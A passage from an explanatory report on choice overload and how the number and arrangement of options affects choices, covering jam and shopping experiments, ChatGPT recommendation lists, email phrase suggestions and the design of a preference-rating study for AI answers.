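1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 0.12, so p ≈ 0.02.

With 24 jams, the share who like at least one should be

1 − (1 − p)²⁴ = 1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.40.

If 15 per cent had bought from the larger display, the usual test would have found no overload, even though another 25 per cent of shoppers would have left without a jam they wanted. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption. Someone who dislikes jam will probably dislike all 24, which would make the expected share lower than 40 per cent.

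The result also depends on which jams are in the short list. Dean and colleagues imagine 23 gooseberry jams, which 10 per cent of people like, and one strawberry jam, which everyone likes. Only 10 per cent of people would buy from a short list without the strawberry jam. Everyone should buy from the full list, but the usual test would detect overload only if fewer than 10 per cent did.

Their remedy is to test many different short lists. The simplest benchmark, which applies regularity to the default option, is that people should refuse the full list no more often than they refuse any of the short ones.

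A stricter benchmark assumes that each person has a fixed ranking of the options, which may differ from other people's. Suppose 20 per cent of people buy when any one of three jams is offered alone, and 40 per cent buy when any two are offered. No one can like two of the jams, because then fewer than 40 per cent would buy from that pair. When all three are offered, 60 per cent should therefore buy and 40 per cent should refuse. The simpler benchmark would allow up to 60 per cent to refuse, because 60 per cent refuse when any pair is offered.

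### Twelve sums and a default

Dean and colleagues tested their method on 1,832 people from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person could keep seven points, worth $3.50, or switch to an option written as a sum, such as "nine minus eight plus two plus four". Of the 12 sums, two were worth more than seven points and one was worth exactly seven. Everyone chose once from the full list and nine times from lists of one or two sums. One randomly selected choice determined their payment.

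People kept the default seven points 22 per cent of the time with the full list and 71 per cent of the time, on average, with the short lists. They usually had good reason to keep them when the list was short, because only 23 of the 78 possible short lists contained a sum worth more than seven points. The usual test doesn't account for this, so it makes the longer list look much better.

Comparing the full list with individual short lists gives the opposite result. People kept the default significantly less often with 15 of the short lists than with the full list, and five of those differences remained significant after a strict correction for making 78 comparisons. Under the stricter benchmark, Dean and colleagues estimate that no more than about 10 per cent of people should have kept the default when they saw the full list. The best sum was worth $5, so anyone who kept the default gave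 up a chance of another $1.50.

Overload seems to have begun with very short lists. When shown two sums, people kept the default seven points more often than they could have if their rankings of the options were fixed, given their choices when shown only one. The data fitted a model in which some people switch to the default when they have two sums to consider.

This experiment shows that the method can find overload that an ordinary comparison would miss, but it is weak evidence of how common overload is. Dean and colleagues chose an artificial task because they thought it would cause overload. Adding up 12 sums is tedious, and some people may reasonably have decided that the extra money wasn't worth the effort. When Dean and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people chose among lotteries, they found no overload, perhaps because the default was obviously worse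 than the lotteries.

Repeating the analysis on older studies would be useful, but few collected enough data. Dean and colleagues found 32 studies that counted default choices. Twenty used a single short list, and the rest recorded too few choices from each list.

Failing the stricter benchmark is not enough reason for a developer to shorten a list. If 15 per cent of shoppers buy from 24 jams and 12 per cent buy from six, the shop sells more with 24, even if an economist would have expected 40 per cent. If a list fails the simpler benchmark, at least one shorter list would get more people to choose something, but the developer has to know which. In the experiment, it would be a list that included the $5 sum. Neither benchmark can detect a decoy that moves people from one sum to another, because the share who keep the default stays the same.

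### A second, third and fourth product on Alibaba

Long, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*, varied the length of a list of recommended products in an experiment with 1.6 million shoppers on the marketplaces of Alibaba, a Chinese retailer. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, the shoppers had asked a seller about a product but not bought it within five minutes. They then received an automatic message showing that product first, either alone or with one, two or three similar ones that an algorithm had selected.

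People were most likely to click and to buy when the message showed two products, and less likely to do either when it showed three or four. If the longer messages also contained the products in the shorter ones, this result violates the simpler benchmark from Dean and colleagues, and with real purchases. It is the best evidence here that a slightly longer list can put people off.

About two-thirds of the fall in purchases came from people who saw the message but never started looking at the products, rather than from people who compared four products and gave up. Long and colleagues suggest that people avoided choosing because they expected to regret a wrong choice, but a message with four products may also have looked more like an advertisement.

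The fall was larger for expensive products and on working days, which fits the idea that overload is worse when a decision is difficult or time is short. It was also larger for beauty products, electronics, and food and drink than for clothes. Two may have worked best because these shoppers already had a product in mind and could compare it with one alternative. A person asking a chatbot for ideas has no product in mind and may want more than two.

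Developers can also make the opposite mistake and see overload where there is none. *Exploring Choice Overload in Related-Article Recommendations in Digital Libraries* (2017), which analysed 3.4 million recommendations of academic articles, reports a lower click-through rate for longer lists and concludes that users might quickly feel overloaded. But lists of ten articles got twice as many clicks as a single recommendation, so the rate per article was about a fifth as high. That drop would be expected if people wanted one or two articles and the best ones came first. The falling rate is therefore not evidence of overload, though the extra clicks don't prove that readers found better articles.

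### Sixty suggestions from ChatGPT

Kim and colleagues ran five studies in February and March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, with 1,481 American adults recruited on Mechanical Turk. They expected people to welcome long lists from ChatGPT because it can tailor suggestions to the person asking.

In the first two studies, with 265 and 315 people, participants imagined asking ChatGPT for the most popular songs and saw a screenshot of its answer. The next two, with 440 and 210 people, were about places to visit in Kyoto. Some participants imagined that the list came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a friend who knew the city (Study 3) or an online travel agent (Study 4). Each participant saw a list of only one length and rated it on seven-point scales.

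| Study and source of the list | Rating | Average rating by number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ChatGPT | Satisfaction | 3: 4.32; 10: 4.45; 20: 4.76; 30: 4.86 |
| 2, ChatGPT | Intention to buy a song | 3: 3.32; 30: 3.46; 60: 3.83 |
| 3, ChatGPT | Intention to visit | 3: 4.84; 20: 5.05; 70: 5.28 |
| 3, friend | Intention to visit | 3: 5.64; 20: 5.80; 70: 5.24 |
| 4, ChatGPT | Intention to visit | 10: 4.93; 60: 5.05 |
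| 4, travel agent | Intention to visit | 10: 5.16; 60: 4.36 |

Ratings of ChatGPT's lists rose with length in the first three studies. The rise was significant in the two song studies, but the difference between three and 70 places in Study 3 narrowly missed significance. By contrast, ratings of the friend's lists fell significantly between 20 and 70 places, and ratings of the travel agent's lists fell significantly between 10 and 60.

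Much of ChatGPT's gain may come from how short the shortest list was. Participants also rated the number of songs from 1 (too few) to 7 (too many), with 4 as optimal, and gave three songs about 2.8 and 60 songs 5.4. Almost any list longer than three songs could therefore have been an improvement. People who saw 60 songs tended to think there were too many, even though they gave that list the highest average satisfaction rating. Study 4 started from a more sensible ten options, and neither satisfaction nor the intention to visit changed significantly when ChatGPT listed 60. The results support the claim that a long list does less harm to ChatGPT than to a friend or a travel agent, but they are weaker evidence that people prefer 60 options to ten.

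In the fifth study, 251 people chose which source they would ask for either up to five or up to 50 places in Kyoto.

| Source chosen | Up to 5 places | Up to 50 places |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 81% | 69% |
| Travel website | 12% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 7% | 15% |

ChatGPT was the least popular source for both list lengths, although Kim and colleagues describe the results as a general preference for it. Its share doubled when people wanted a long list, but this increase also narrowly missed significance.

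### Rating a list and choosing from it

Participants in the first four studies didn't have to pick a song or a destination, and those in the fifth chose only whom to ask. So nobody had to compare the options and give up all but one, which is the part of choosing that is supposed to cause overload. The results are consistent with those of Iyengar and Lepper, whose larger jam display attracted more people and whose longer list of chocolates was more enjoyable to choose from. In their studies, the harm from larger selections appeared when shoppers decided whether to buy jam and when people judged the chocolate they had picked.

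Real and hypothetical choices gave similar results in the 2010 meta-analysis, so it is not enough to object that the scenarios were imaginary. But people in the meta-analysis's hypothetical experiments still had to choose, and the jelly-bean experiment in the earlier table suggests that this matters. People who first decided whether to buy from the selection liked the longer list better, whereas those who first had to pick a jelly bean showed some overload. Kim and colleagues asked how much people wanted to buy any one of the songs, without making them pick one first, so their question resembles the version in which people preferred the longer list.

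The evidence for personalisation is even weaker. Kim and colleagues never asked participants whether the list suited them personally. In the song studies, ChatGPT was supposedly listing the most popular songs, and everyone given the same list length saw the same screenshot. A friend would presumably know a traveller's tastes at least as well as a chatbot given one request, yet a long list from the friend got lower ratings.

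The researchers did measure how accurate people thought the list was. In the song studies, a statistical analysis suggested that longer lists seemed more accurate and that this raised satisfaction. But people rated accuracy and satisfaction together, and someone who likes a list may rate it highly on both. In Study 4, perceived accuracy was slightly but not significantly higher with 60 ChatGPT suggestions than with ten, and satisfaction was no higher.

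People may expect different things from each source. A friend who sends 70 places has not done the sorting that makes a friend's advice useful, while few people in early 2023 knew what to expect from ChatGPT. To test personalisation, researchers could give everyone the same 60 places and tell half of them that ChatGPT had chosen the places to match their answers to a questionnaire. If personalisation is the reason, that half should react better to the long list than the other half, and the difference should be smaller with a short list.

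No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how the length of a chatbot's recommendation list affects what people choose and how satisfied they are afterwards. Researchers have, however, measured the drawbacks of extra phrase suggestions for people writing emails. Kim and colleagues propose that people may tolerate long lists from ChatGPT because they can narrow them down by asking follow-up questions. Their participants saw a screenshot and could not do this, but ordinary users can ask, for example, for the best five places on a rainy day. The model then does much of the choosing, and a long list can make its choices less accurate, as Rajput and colleagues found with Jev.

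## Showing one, three or six phrase suggestions in email

Someone writing with phrase suggestions may see a new list every few words, so even a short delay per list adds up. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, found that people accepted a suggestion almost twice as often when they saw six at a time instead of one, but took about a minute longer to write an email of much the same length.

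### Four emails each

The 156 participants each wrote four short emails on a computer, such as birthday wishes to a manager. Of the participants, 40 per cent were native English speakers. They wrote one email with no suggestions and the others with one, three or six suggestions at a time. The suggestions came from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which Buschek and colleagues had trained further on about 236,000 emails from the energy company Enron. Whenever the writer paused for a quarter of a second, the system requested a list of phrases, each up to four words long. The writer could pick one or keep typing, which dismissed the list.

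| Measure | None | One | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from which people accepted a phrase and kept it | | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Accepted phrases that people then edited | | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Words per email that came from suggestions | | 14.7 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| Words per email | 44 | 45 | 48 | 47 |
| Time per email | 196 s | 188 s | 209 s | 247 s |
| Time to choose an accepted phrase | | 2.4 s | 4.0 s | 5.5 s |
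| People who called the number "just right" | | 34% | 62% | 44% |

Acceptance was significantly higher with three or six suggestions than with one, but editing fell significantly only with six. With six to choose from, writers may find a phrase that needs no editing instead of having to fix a single suggestion that is nearly right. Emails took significantly longer to write with six suggestions than with one or none, but the other differences in writing time could be due to chance.

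Choosing phrases explains only part of the extra minute. People accepted about eight phrases per email and took about three seconds longer to choose each one when they had six suggestions, which accounts for roughly 26 of the 59 extra seconds. They may have spent much of the rest reading lists from which they chose nothing.

The suggestions also changed the wording. Phrases like "let me know if you have any questions" were three to ten times as common in interview emails written with suggestions. Phrases with the word "lovely" were 14 times as common in birthday emails written without suggestions.

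### Native and non-native writers

In the statistical model that Buschek and colleagues fitted, showing native speakers three suggestions instead of one raised their odds of accepting a suggestion by 49 per cent, and showing six raised the odds by the same amount. For non-native speakers, the model implies that the odds doubled with three suggestions and nearly tripled with six.

Non-native speakers may recognise a good phrase that they would not have thought of, though they may also be less likely to notice when a phrase is awkward. Buschek and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their data cannot distinguish between them because nobody rated the finished emails.

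### Speed against ideas

Buschek and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between efficiency and "ideation", meaning help with what to write next and how to word it. A single likely phrase takes little time to read and can save some typing. Several phrases take longer to read, but one of them may be better than what the writer had in mind. In their comments, 22 per cent of participants mentioned inspiration and 15 per cent mentioned efficiency.

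Whether these results show choice overload depends on the measure. People dismissed fewer lists when the lists were longer, which suggests no overload, but they took longest to write emails with six suggestions and liked having three best. Meta-analyses of choice overload reduce each comparison to one number, which can hide this trade-off. A tool for quick replies could reasonably show one phrase, and a tool for people writing in a second language could reasonably show six.

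The evidence about how the number of suggestions affects speed is firmer than the evidence about how it affects ideas. Participants rated how much the suggestions had influenced the content and wording of each email, and Buschek and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of suggestions on those ratings. Higher acceptance may mean that people found better phrases, but it does not show that they had more ideas.

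Stories provide a more direct test because other people can judge them. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some could request one starting idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest had none. A separate group of 600 readers rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Stories by writers who could request up to five ideas scored 5.1 per cent higher for usefulness than stories by those who could request one. The usefulness scale covered whether a story suited its audience and could become a publishable book. The least creative writers gained most from the ideas, much as the non-native writers gained most from extra phrases.

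These writers saw the ideas one at a time and requested an average of only 2.55 of the five available. The stories in both AI groups were more alike than those people wrote without AI. Extra ideas from one model can therefore help each writer without adding variety overall.

### What a click means when the system wrote the list

Developers of writing tools often have only a log of which suggestions people accepted, without ratings from readers. The acceptance rate can rise because the phrases fit better or because people see more of them.

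Suppose that every suggestion has a quality from 1 to 10, with each value equally likely, and that a writer accepts a phrase only if it is a 10.

| Suggestions shown | Average quality of all | Average quality of the best | Lists with an accepted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 10% |
| 3 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 27% |
| 6 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 47% |

The model is equally good in the top and bottom rows, but in the bottom row it makes six suggestions instead of one. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) makes the same point about product ideas, where the quality of the best idea depends on how many there are and how much they vary, as well as on their average quality. Dividing by the number of suggestions does not solve the problem, because the rate per suggestion falls from 10 per cent to about 8 even though the quality is the same. The same happened with the longer lists of academic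 articles.

In the email experiment, acceptance rose only from 10 to 19 per cent. The system listed GPT-2's most likely phrases in order, so the lower ones probably fitted less well, and some people may not have read that far. The phrases may also have been rewordings of one another, since the system didn't select for variety. A few participants asked for more variety in meaning rather than wording. If a developer trained a reward model on these picks, rewordings of one phrase could split the picks between them, as the near-copies did in the earlier example of three responses.

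A phrase can also get more clicks when the alternatives are weak. Suppose now that the writer accepts the best phrase on the list if it scores at least 6. The writer clicks a phrase that scores 7 when the others score 3 and 4, but not when another scores 9. The log records the same phrase as accepted in the first case and rejected in the second. Like a rater's choice, a click shows only a preference over the alternatives, which for a writer include typing something else.

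That extra alternative makes a click better evidence that a phrase is useful than a rater's forced choice. But people differ in how good a phrase must be before they accept it, and they may accept worse ones when typing is slow or tiring. With three suggestions, each extra character also made a phrase about 2 per cent more likely to be selected, perhaps because longer phrases save more typing.

The acceptance rate also depends on when the system offers suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that programmers accept about 30 per cent of the code completions they see in JetBrains code editors. A perfect filter that withheld every completion programmers would reject would raise the rate to 100 per cent, but programmers would still accept the same code.

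### First on the list

With three suggestions, people selected the first 7.3 per cent of the time, the second 5.6 per cent and the third 4.0 per cent. With six, the rates fell from 5.8 per cent for the first to 1.6 per cent for the last two. The first phrase was the one GPT-2 ranked most likely, the first that people read and the only one they could accept by pressing the Tab key alone, so these figures cannot show how much position matters.

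In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed programmers two code completions from different models in random order, one above the other. When programmers accepted a completion, they took the top one 86 per cent of the time. Because the order was random, quality cannot explain this. The keystrokes might explain it, because Tab accepted the top completion and Shift+Tab the bottom one.

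Chi and colleagues doubt that people pressed Tab automatically, because accepting the top completion took a median of six seconds. But people could have spent that time reading only the top completion. Those who chose the bottom completion took nine seconds, and longer when the two completions were similar.

Even with a random order, the bias makes each vote less informative. Suppose that 72 per cent of votes go to the top completion regardless of quality, and the other 28 per cent go to the one the voter prefers. If the models were equally good, this would produce the 86 per cent figure. A model that people preferred 70 per cent of the time would then win only 56 per cent of votes, so the developer would need many more votes to be sure of its lead.

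Common design advice can make the problem worse. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends listing the most likely option first, selecting it by default where appropriate, and learning from people's selections. A system that did all of this could list a phrase first, record clicks that the phrase got partly because of its position, and then keep it first because of those clicks.

Researchers can avoid this by controlling what goes into the list. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) generated 15 possible continuations of a writer's text, removed duplicates, picked five at random to show, and planted an error in two of them. In the experiment in *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students saw eight writing suggestions, some sound and some flawed, and part of the group had to accept or reject each one separately. Both designs let researchers check whether people accept good suggestions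 more often than bad ones, which they cannot learn from an ordinary log.

### Whether the trade persists with newer models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison of one, three and six suggestions with a current model. But later studies suggest that people still find alternatives effortful to read and that many want them anyway.

The closest study, by some of the same research group, is *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025). In it, 126 people answered emails on their phones in three ways: by hand, with an AI system that drafted the whole reply, and with one that suggested six responses to any sentence they tapped. Unlike the 2021 system, the six-response system was designed to offer varied responses, with two positive, two neutral and two negative. It showed two at a time and tried to put one positive and one negative response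 on the first page.

| Measure | By hand | Whole reply | Sentence suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per email | 3.2 min | 2.0 min | 3.0 min |
| Emails that missed a key point | 13% | 18% | 23% |
| People who liked it best | 4% | 49% | 44% |

A third of the accepted responses came from the second or third page, so some people looked past the first page. People left 92 per cent of accepted responses unedited. But the emails with sentence suggestions were the most likely to omit something the instructions asked for, so accepting a response unedited doesn't prove it was right.

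People who preferred the whole reply mostly mentioned efficiency, and those who preferred sentence suggestions mentioned control far more often. This resembles the earlier trade-off, but the sentence system could also rewrite the full email. Zindulka and colleagues always offered six responses, so their study cannot show whether two would have worked as well.

*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) counted the suggestions people received over a session but did not vary how many appeared together. People who received more suggestions reported more mental demand and effort, but they also wrote more words, which could account for the extra effort. Eighty per cent of participants appreciated the suggestions.

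Alternatives from different models may add more variety than extra ones from the same model. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) reports that people wrote better essays with one or two language models than alone. Their ideas became more alike with one model but not significantly so with two. However, the two models had different roles, which may have mattered more than the number of models.

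For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the alternatives can be whole courses of action. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) tested a display of the different paths an agent could have taken on a vaguely specified task. The display reduced overreliance on the agent's output and most participants preferred it, but it increased mental effort.

Evidence on larger sets comes from design rather than writing or coding. In the drone experiment, Xu and colleagues found that students were less accurate at picking the best design from eight or 16 than from two. Some decline is inevitable, because a student who guesses is right half the time with two designs but one time in eight with eight.

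Better models could strengthen the case for showing either one suggestion or several in email. Writers have less reason to read the other suggestions if the first usually fits, but those suggestions may be worth the extra seconds if they differ in meaning and not just in wording.

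## Designing one preference study from start to finish

Suppose a team must decide whether its AI assistant should give short or detailed answers, and how many alternative answers to offer. The assistant writes two answers to each of 300 real user questions, a short one of about 60 words and a detailed one of about 240. Paid raters will compare the answers, and the team will then try different displays on users.

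Nobody appears to have tested a full design like the one below. In the table, "tested" means researchers have compared the measure with an alternative in the setting given, and "inferred" means it follows from arithmetic or from experiments on something else.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Pairs instead of single scores | Tested with people and language models, with no clear winner |
| Random order and position | Inferred from measured position effects |
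| Removing near-copies | Inferred from calculations and simulated raters |
| "Neither" and tie buttons | "Don't know" options tested in surveys |
| Planted decoys | Tested with products and web articles, not with people choosing between AI answers |
| Neutral question wording | Wording tested in a computer game |
| Both answers visible while raters give reasons | Inferred from the choice-blindness experiment |
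| Keeping inconsistent raters in the main result | Inferred; the effect of removing them tested on harm ratings |
| Trying several numbers of answers on users | Tested with shoppers and email writers |
| Labelled groups and a "more detail" button | Inferred |
| Showing answers one at a time | Tested in other settings, with drawbacks |

### Choosing a format

The team could ask raters to compare pairs, score answers one at a time, rank a whole set, or make best–worst choices. In a best–worst choice, the rater picks only the best and worst answers in a set. With four answers, this determines the order of five of the six possible pairs, because the best answer beats the other three and the middle two beat the worst. In general, a best–worst choice among K answers determines the order of 2K − 3 pairs, so a set of nine gives 15 pairs out of 36.

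| Format, with four answers | Answers to read | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair separately | 12 | 6 |
| Single scores | 4 | 6, minus any ties |
| Full ranking | 4 | 6 |
| Best–worst choice | 4 | 5 |

Best–worst choices need only two decisions per set, so they should tire raters less than ranking nine answers. No published study seems to compare the two formats for AI outputs. When raters picked only a favourite from three responses, near-copies caused an error. Having raters also name the worst response avoids this error, because the best and worst of three determine the full ranking. But both formats show other answers alongside each pair, and one misreading can affect several pairs.

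This team has only two kinds of answer to compare, so it has little reason to accept that risk. The harder decision is whether to use paired comparisons or single scores.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested these two formats using four language models, not people, as judges. For each pair of chatbot responses, they rewrote the one a judge had ranked lower to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. When the judges compared the two responses directly, the rewriting reversed about 35 per cent of their verdicts. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 7, it reversed only about 9 per cent.

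In another test, the judges usually picked a winner when they should have called a tie. They had to assess only whether responses followed formatting instructions, and both responses in each pair did. They gave the two equal scores 85 to 93 per cent of the time, but called only 2 to 7 per cent of the direct comparisons a tie.

Stability alone is weak evidence that a judge is accurate, because a judge that gave every response the same score would never reverse a verdict. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested responses that broke the instructions, and judges that scored each response on its own still identified the better one, even when the worse one sounded confident. The paper's conclusion that single scores are safer for checking whether responses follow instructions is therefore reasonable for these judges.

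The evidence from people is less favourable to single scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that raters agreed about equally well in both formats, and translators in Song and colleagues' study marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations together. The team therefore uses pairs for its main result.

The study also has a separate group of raters score one answer to each question without seeing the other. Most users will see a single answer, so this is closer to their experience. If detailed answers win 65 per cent of the pairs but score no higher alone, their advantage may depend on the comparison. Scoring answers separately requires more raters. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the study needs about 390 independent scores for each kind of answer to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points.

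### What a pair leaves in place

Showing only two answers at a time rules out decoys, near-copies that split the vote, and middle options, but each answer still affects how the other looks. A 60-word answer may seem complete by itself but thin beside a 240-word answer, which may in turn seem padded rather than thorough. No choice of pairs can remove this contrast, which is another reason to collect some scores for answers shown alone.

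Position also affects choices, even when the options are identical. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

The team therefore puts the short answer on the left for half the raters, chosen at random. If raters favour the right-hand side, both kinds of answer benefit equally and the overall result is about right. Individual judgments can still be wrong, which matters if the team later trains a reward model on them. To reduce this error, the team should collect judgments of each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments per question.

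Earlier pairs can also influence how raters judge later ones. Someone who has just read several excellent, detailed answers may be harder on the next one. Shuffling the questions stops this from always affecting the same answers, and the team can check for it by looking at each rater's first judgment, which no earlier pair could have influenced. An 80 per cent chance of telling a 55–45 preference from an even split requires about 780 independent choices, so 800 raters would be enough for this check.

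If each of the 800 raters judges 20 pairs, the team gets 16,000 judgments, or about 53 per question. Each rater reads about 6,000 words, which takes 25 minutes at 240 words a minute. At $15 an hour, the reading alone costs about $5,000. Because each rater makes several judgments, the team can also tell whether 60 per cent of people always want detail or everyone wants it 60 per cent of the time.

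### Building the option sets

The team first removes near-copies, which can split votes and distort averages. Software can find likely duplicates, but a person should check them. Checking takes time, and removing near-copies may discard small differences that some raters care about.

The answers should also differ as little as possible in anything but detail. The language-model judges changed many verdicts when only the tone changed, and people may do so too. If the detailed answers also sound more confident, the team could conclude that people prefer detail when they actually prefer confidence. The team therefore asks the assistant for the same tone in both versions and has someone check the facts. Detailed answers contain more claims, so they have more chances to be wrong. The team should record errors instead of discarding every faulty pair, because discarding them would hide the added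 risk of error that comes with detail.

Each rater then gets a random selection of questions. If raters chose their own topics, programmers might pick coding questions and cooks might pick recipes, so an apparent difference between topics could come from differences between the raters.

Below each pair are two extra buttons, "about equally good" and "neither is good enough". They need to be separate because only the second shows that both answers failed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite survey research in which the pattern of answers changed dramatically when people could say "I don't know". They argue that people with no opinion often give one if the form requires an answer.

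The "equally good" and "neither" buttons leave the team with fewer clear choices, and tired raters may use them as a shortcut. The team also has to decide in advance how to count these answers, since different rules for ties rank translation systems differently. Suppose raters choose the detailed answer 45 per cent of the time, the short one 35 per cent, "equally good" 12 per cent and "neither" 8 per cent. The detailed answer wins 56 per cent of the clear choices but only 45 per cent of all judgments. Publishing all four figures lets readers apply a different rule.

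For every judgment, the team records:

- the question and the full text of every answer shown
- the position of each answer and whether the rater scrolled to the end
- the version of the interface, including any option selected in advance
- the place of the judgment in the rater's session
- the response, including ties and refusals, and the time it took

The interface version belongs on the list because even small interface changes can noticeably change how people behave, according to Apple's advice in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*. A full record also lets the team fit a context-dependent model later if the option sets varied. However, it takes more storage and creates a greater duty to protect privacy, since users' questions may contain personal details.

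### Planting a decoy

The pairs can't show how a third answer would affect the choice. If the team plans to offer three or more answers, or to train on choices from larger sets, it can test this by adding a decoy.

If the detailed answer is the target, the decoy could be a similar detailed answer that repeats itself and omits a useful step. The team first runs the pairwise check from Rath and colleagues, in which the decoy should lose to the target but roughly tie with the short answer. A tie is possible because people who want detail may prefer even a repetitive detailed answer to a short one. The team should use questions for which its main results show that the short and detailed answers are about equally popular.

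One group of raters then chooses between the short and detailed answers, and another chooses from the same two plus the decoy. If the detailed answer's share rises, regularity has failed. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares without and with the decoy. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the decoy has no effect. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift of the chosen size. For a rise from 50 to 55 per cent,

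n ≈ 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560.

| Target's share rises from 50% to | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 53% | 4,350 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 59% | 480 |

The bottom row shows roughly the average effect from the 1982 product experiment. A team that planned its study to detect an effect that large would probably miss a five-point effect, which is still large enough to matter in training data.

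There are two ways to reduce the cost. One is to give each person ten questions. If a person's choices correlate at 0.1, ten of them are worth about 5.3 independent choices, so about 300 people per group would be enough. The test should cover many questions anyway, because one odd decoy could otherwise decide the result. But people who see ten bad detailed answers may notice the pattern.

The other is to give one group a decoy for the detailed answer and the second group a decoy for the short answer. If each decoy raises its target's share from 50 to 55 per cent, and few people choose the decoys, the detailed answer's share will be about 55 per cent in the first group and 45 per cent in the second. Detecting that difference takes only about 390 people per group. However, both groups see three answers, so the comparison cannot show whether either answer's share is higher than it would be without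 a decoy.

Even if the shares were identical, with 1,560 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from a fall of about 3.5 percentage points to a rise of about 3.5. For these decoys, the team could then rule out an effect as large as the one in 1982, but not a shift of two points.

Using a language model would cost less than recruiting 3,120 people, but the model may respond to different things. In a smaller test, Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama models rank three responses, then replaced one of them with a fourth. This reversed the order of the two unchanged responses in 7 to 11 per cent of cases when the replaced response came last in the list, and in 14 to 17 per cent when it came first. They did not select the replacements as decoys, so the reversals are little evidence of which way a decoy would shift people's preferences.

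### Wording the question and training raters

The wording of a question can change what raters report. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple computer game. A vehicle moves across a grid, losing points for each move and gaining them for collecting coins and reaching a goal. The researchers taught people these rules and asked them to compare pairs of short routes.

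People can judge a route by the points it collects or by how close its moves are to the best possible play. These criteria can rank routes differently. For example, a route that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal collects more points now but is the worse decision. The researchers tried to move people towards one criterion by displaying the relevant figure beside each route, training people to calculate it, or changing the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making.

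| Change | People in each group | Moved people towards points collected? | Moved people towards quality of decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

In a version of the game with random events, a new question did not significantly move people towards the way of judging that the researchers intended, but it did move them towards another. So a team cannot assume that people will understand a question as planned.

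The groups that received training or new questions were very small, although each person judged 50 pairs. The researchers also removed and replaced participants who misunderstood the game or seemed inattentive, including 33 of 60 in the main question-wording experiment and 19 of 49 in the first training experiment. Only one of those 19 came from the group that learned to judge decisions, compared with nine from each of the other two, so the people who remained in each group may have differed in more than their training.

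To compare short and detailed answers, the team could ask raters "Which answer is better?" or "Which answer would you rather have received?" The first question may lead raters to reward thoroughness, as a teacher would. The second is closer to the decision the team has to make, so the team asks most raters that one and gives the first to a random fifth. If the results differ, the team will know that its conclusion depends on the wording. Splitting the raters leaves a smaller sample for the main question.

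The study's designers also need to choose carefully what information to show beside the answers. Word counts would make length easier to compare and might lead raters to give it more weight than users do, since users don't see such counts. Showing scores for accuracy and brevity could also make raters more susceptible to decoys.

Training raters raises a more basic problem, because the data might record the team's opinion instead of the raters'. The team could teach raters to score accuracy and brevity separately, add the scores and choose the answer with the higher total. Raters who followed this rule would ignore decoys, and their choices would fit a model that gives each answer one score. But they would also be applying the team's judgment of how much brevity should count.

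Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to change what people value, only how people turn those values into a stated preference. They add that no model will match people's ordinary choices perfectly, so it makes sense to bring those choices closer to the model as well as improving the model. The distinction is clear in their game because they taught everyone the same point values, which also let them check whether the reward function learned from people's choices led to good play. It usually did so more often after their changes, but training people to count points produced worse results than no training, even though the trained people's choices fitted the model better.

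There is no established correct value for an extra paragraph of detail, so if trained raters choose more short answers, the team can't tell whether they are expressing their own taste more clearly or have adopted the trainer's. The team therefore trains raters to read both answers fully, use the buttons correctly and recognise factual errors, but not how to weigh detail against brevity. Their choices will be noisier without that guidance, so the team will need to collect more of them.

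### Asking for reasons

Wu tested how far raters' written reasons can be trusted as evidence that they thought about their choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After ten of the choices, they had to explain their decision on a new page that showed only the response they had supposedly chosen. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the response they had rejected.

People failed to report 91 per cent of these 200 swaps. Failing to notice that one's choice has changed is called choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it with photographs of faces. In 21 per cent of the swaps, people justified their choice with something from the response they had rejected. In about 35 per cent, their reasons matched the response they had originally chosen, even though they reported no swap. Some may have written from memory without rereading the page, or noticed the swap and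 said nothing.

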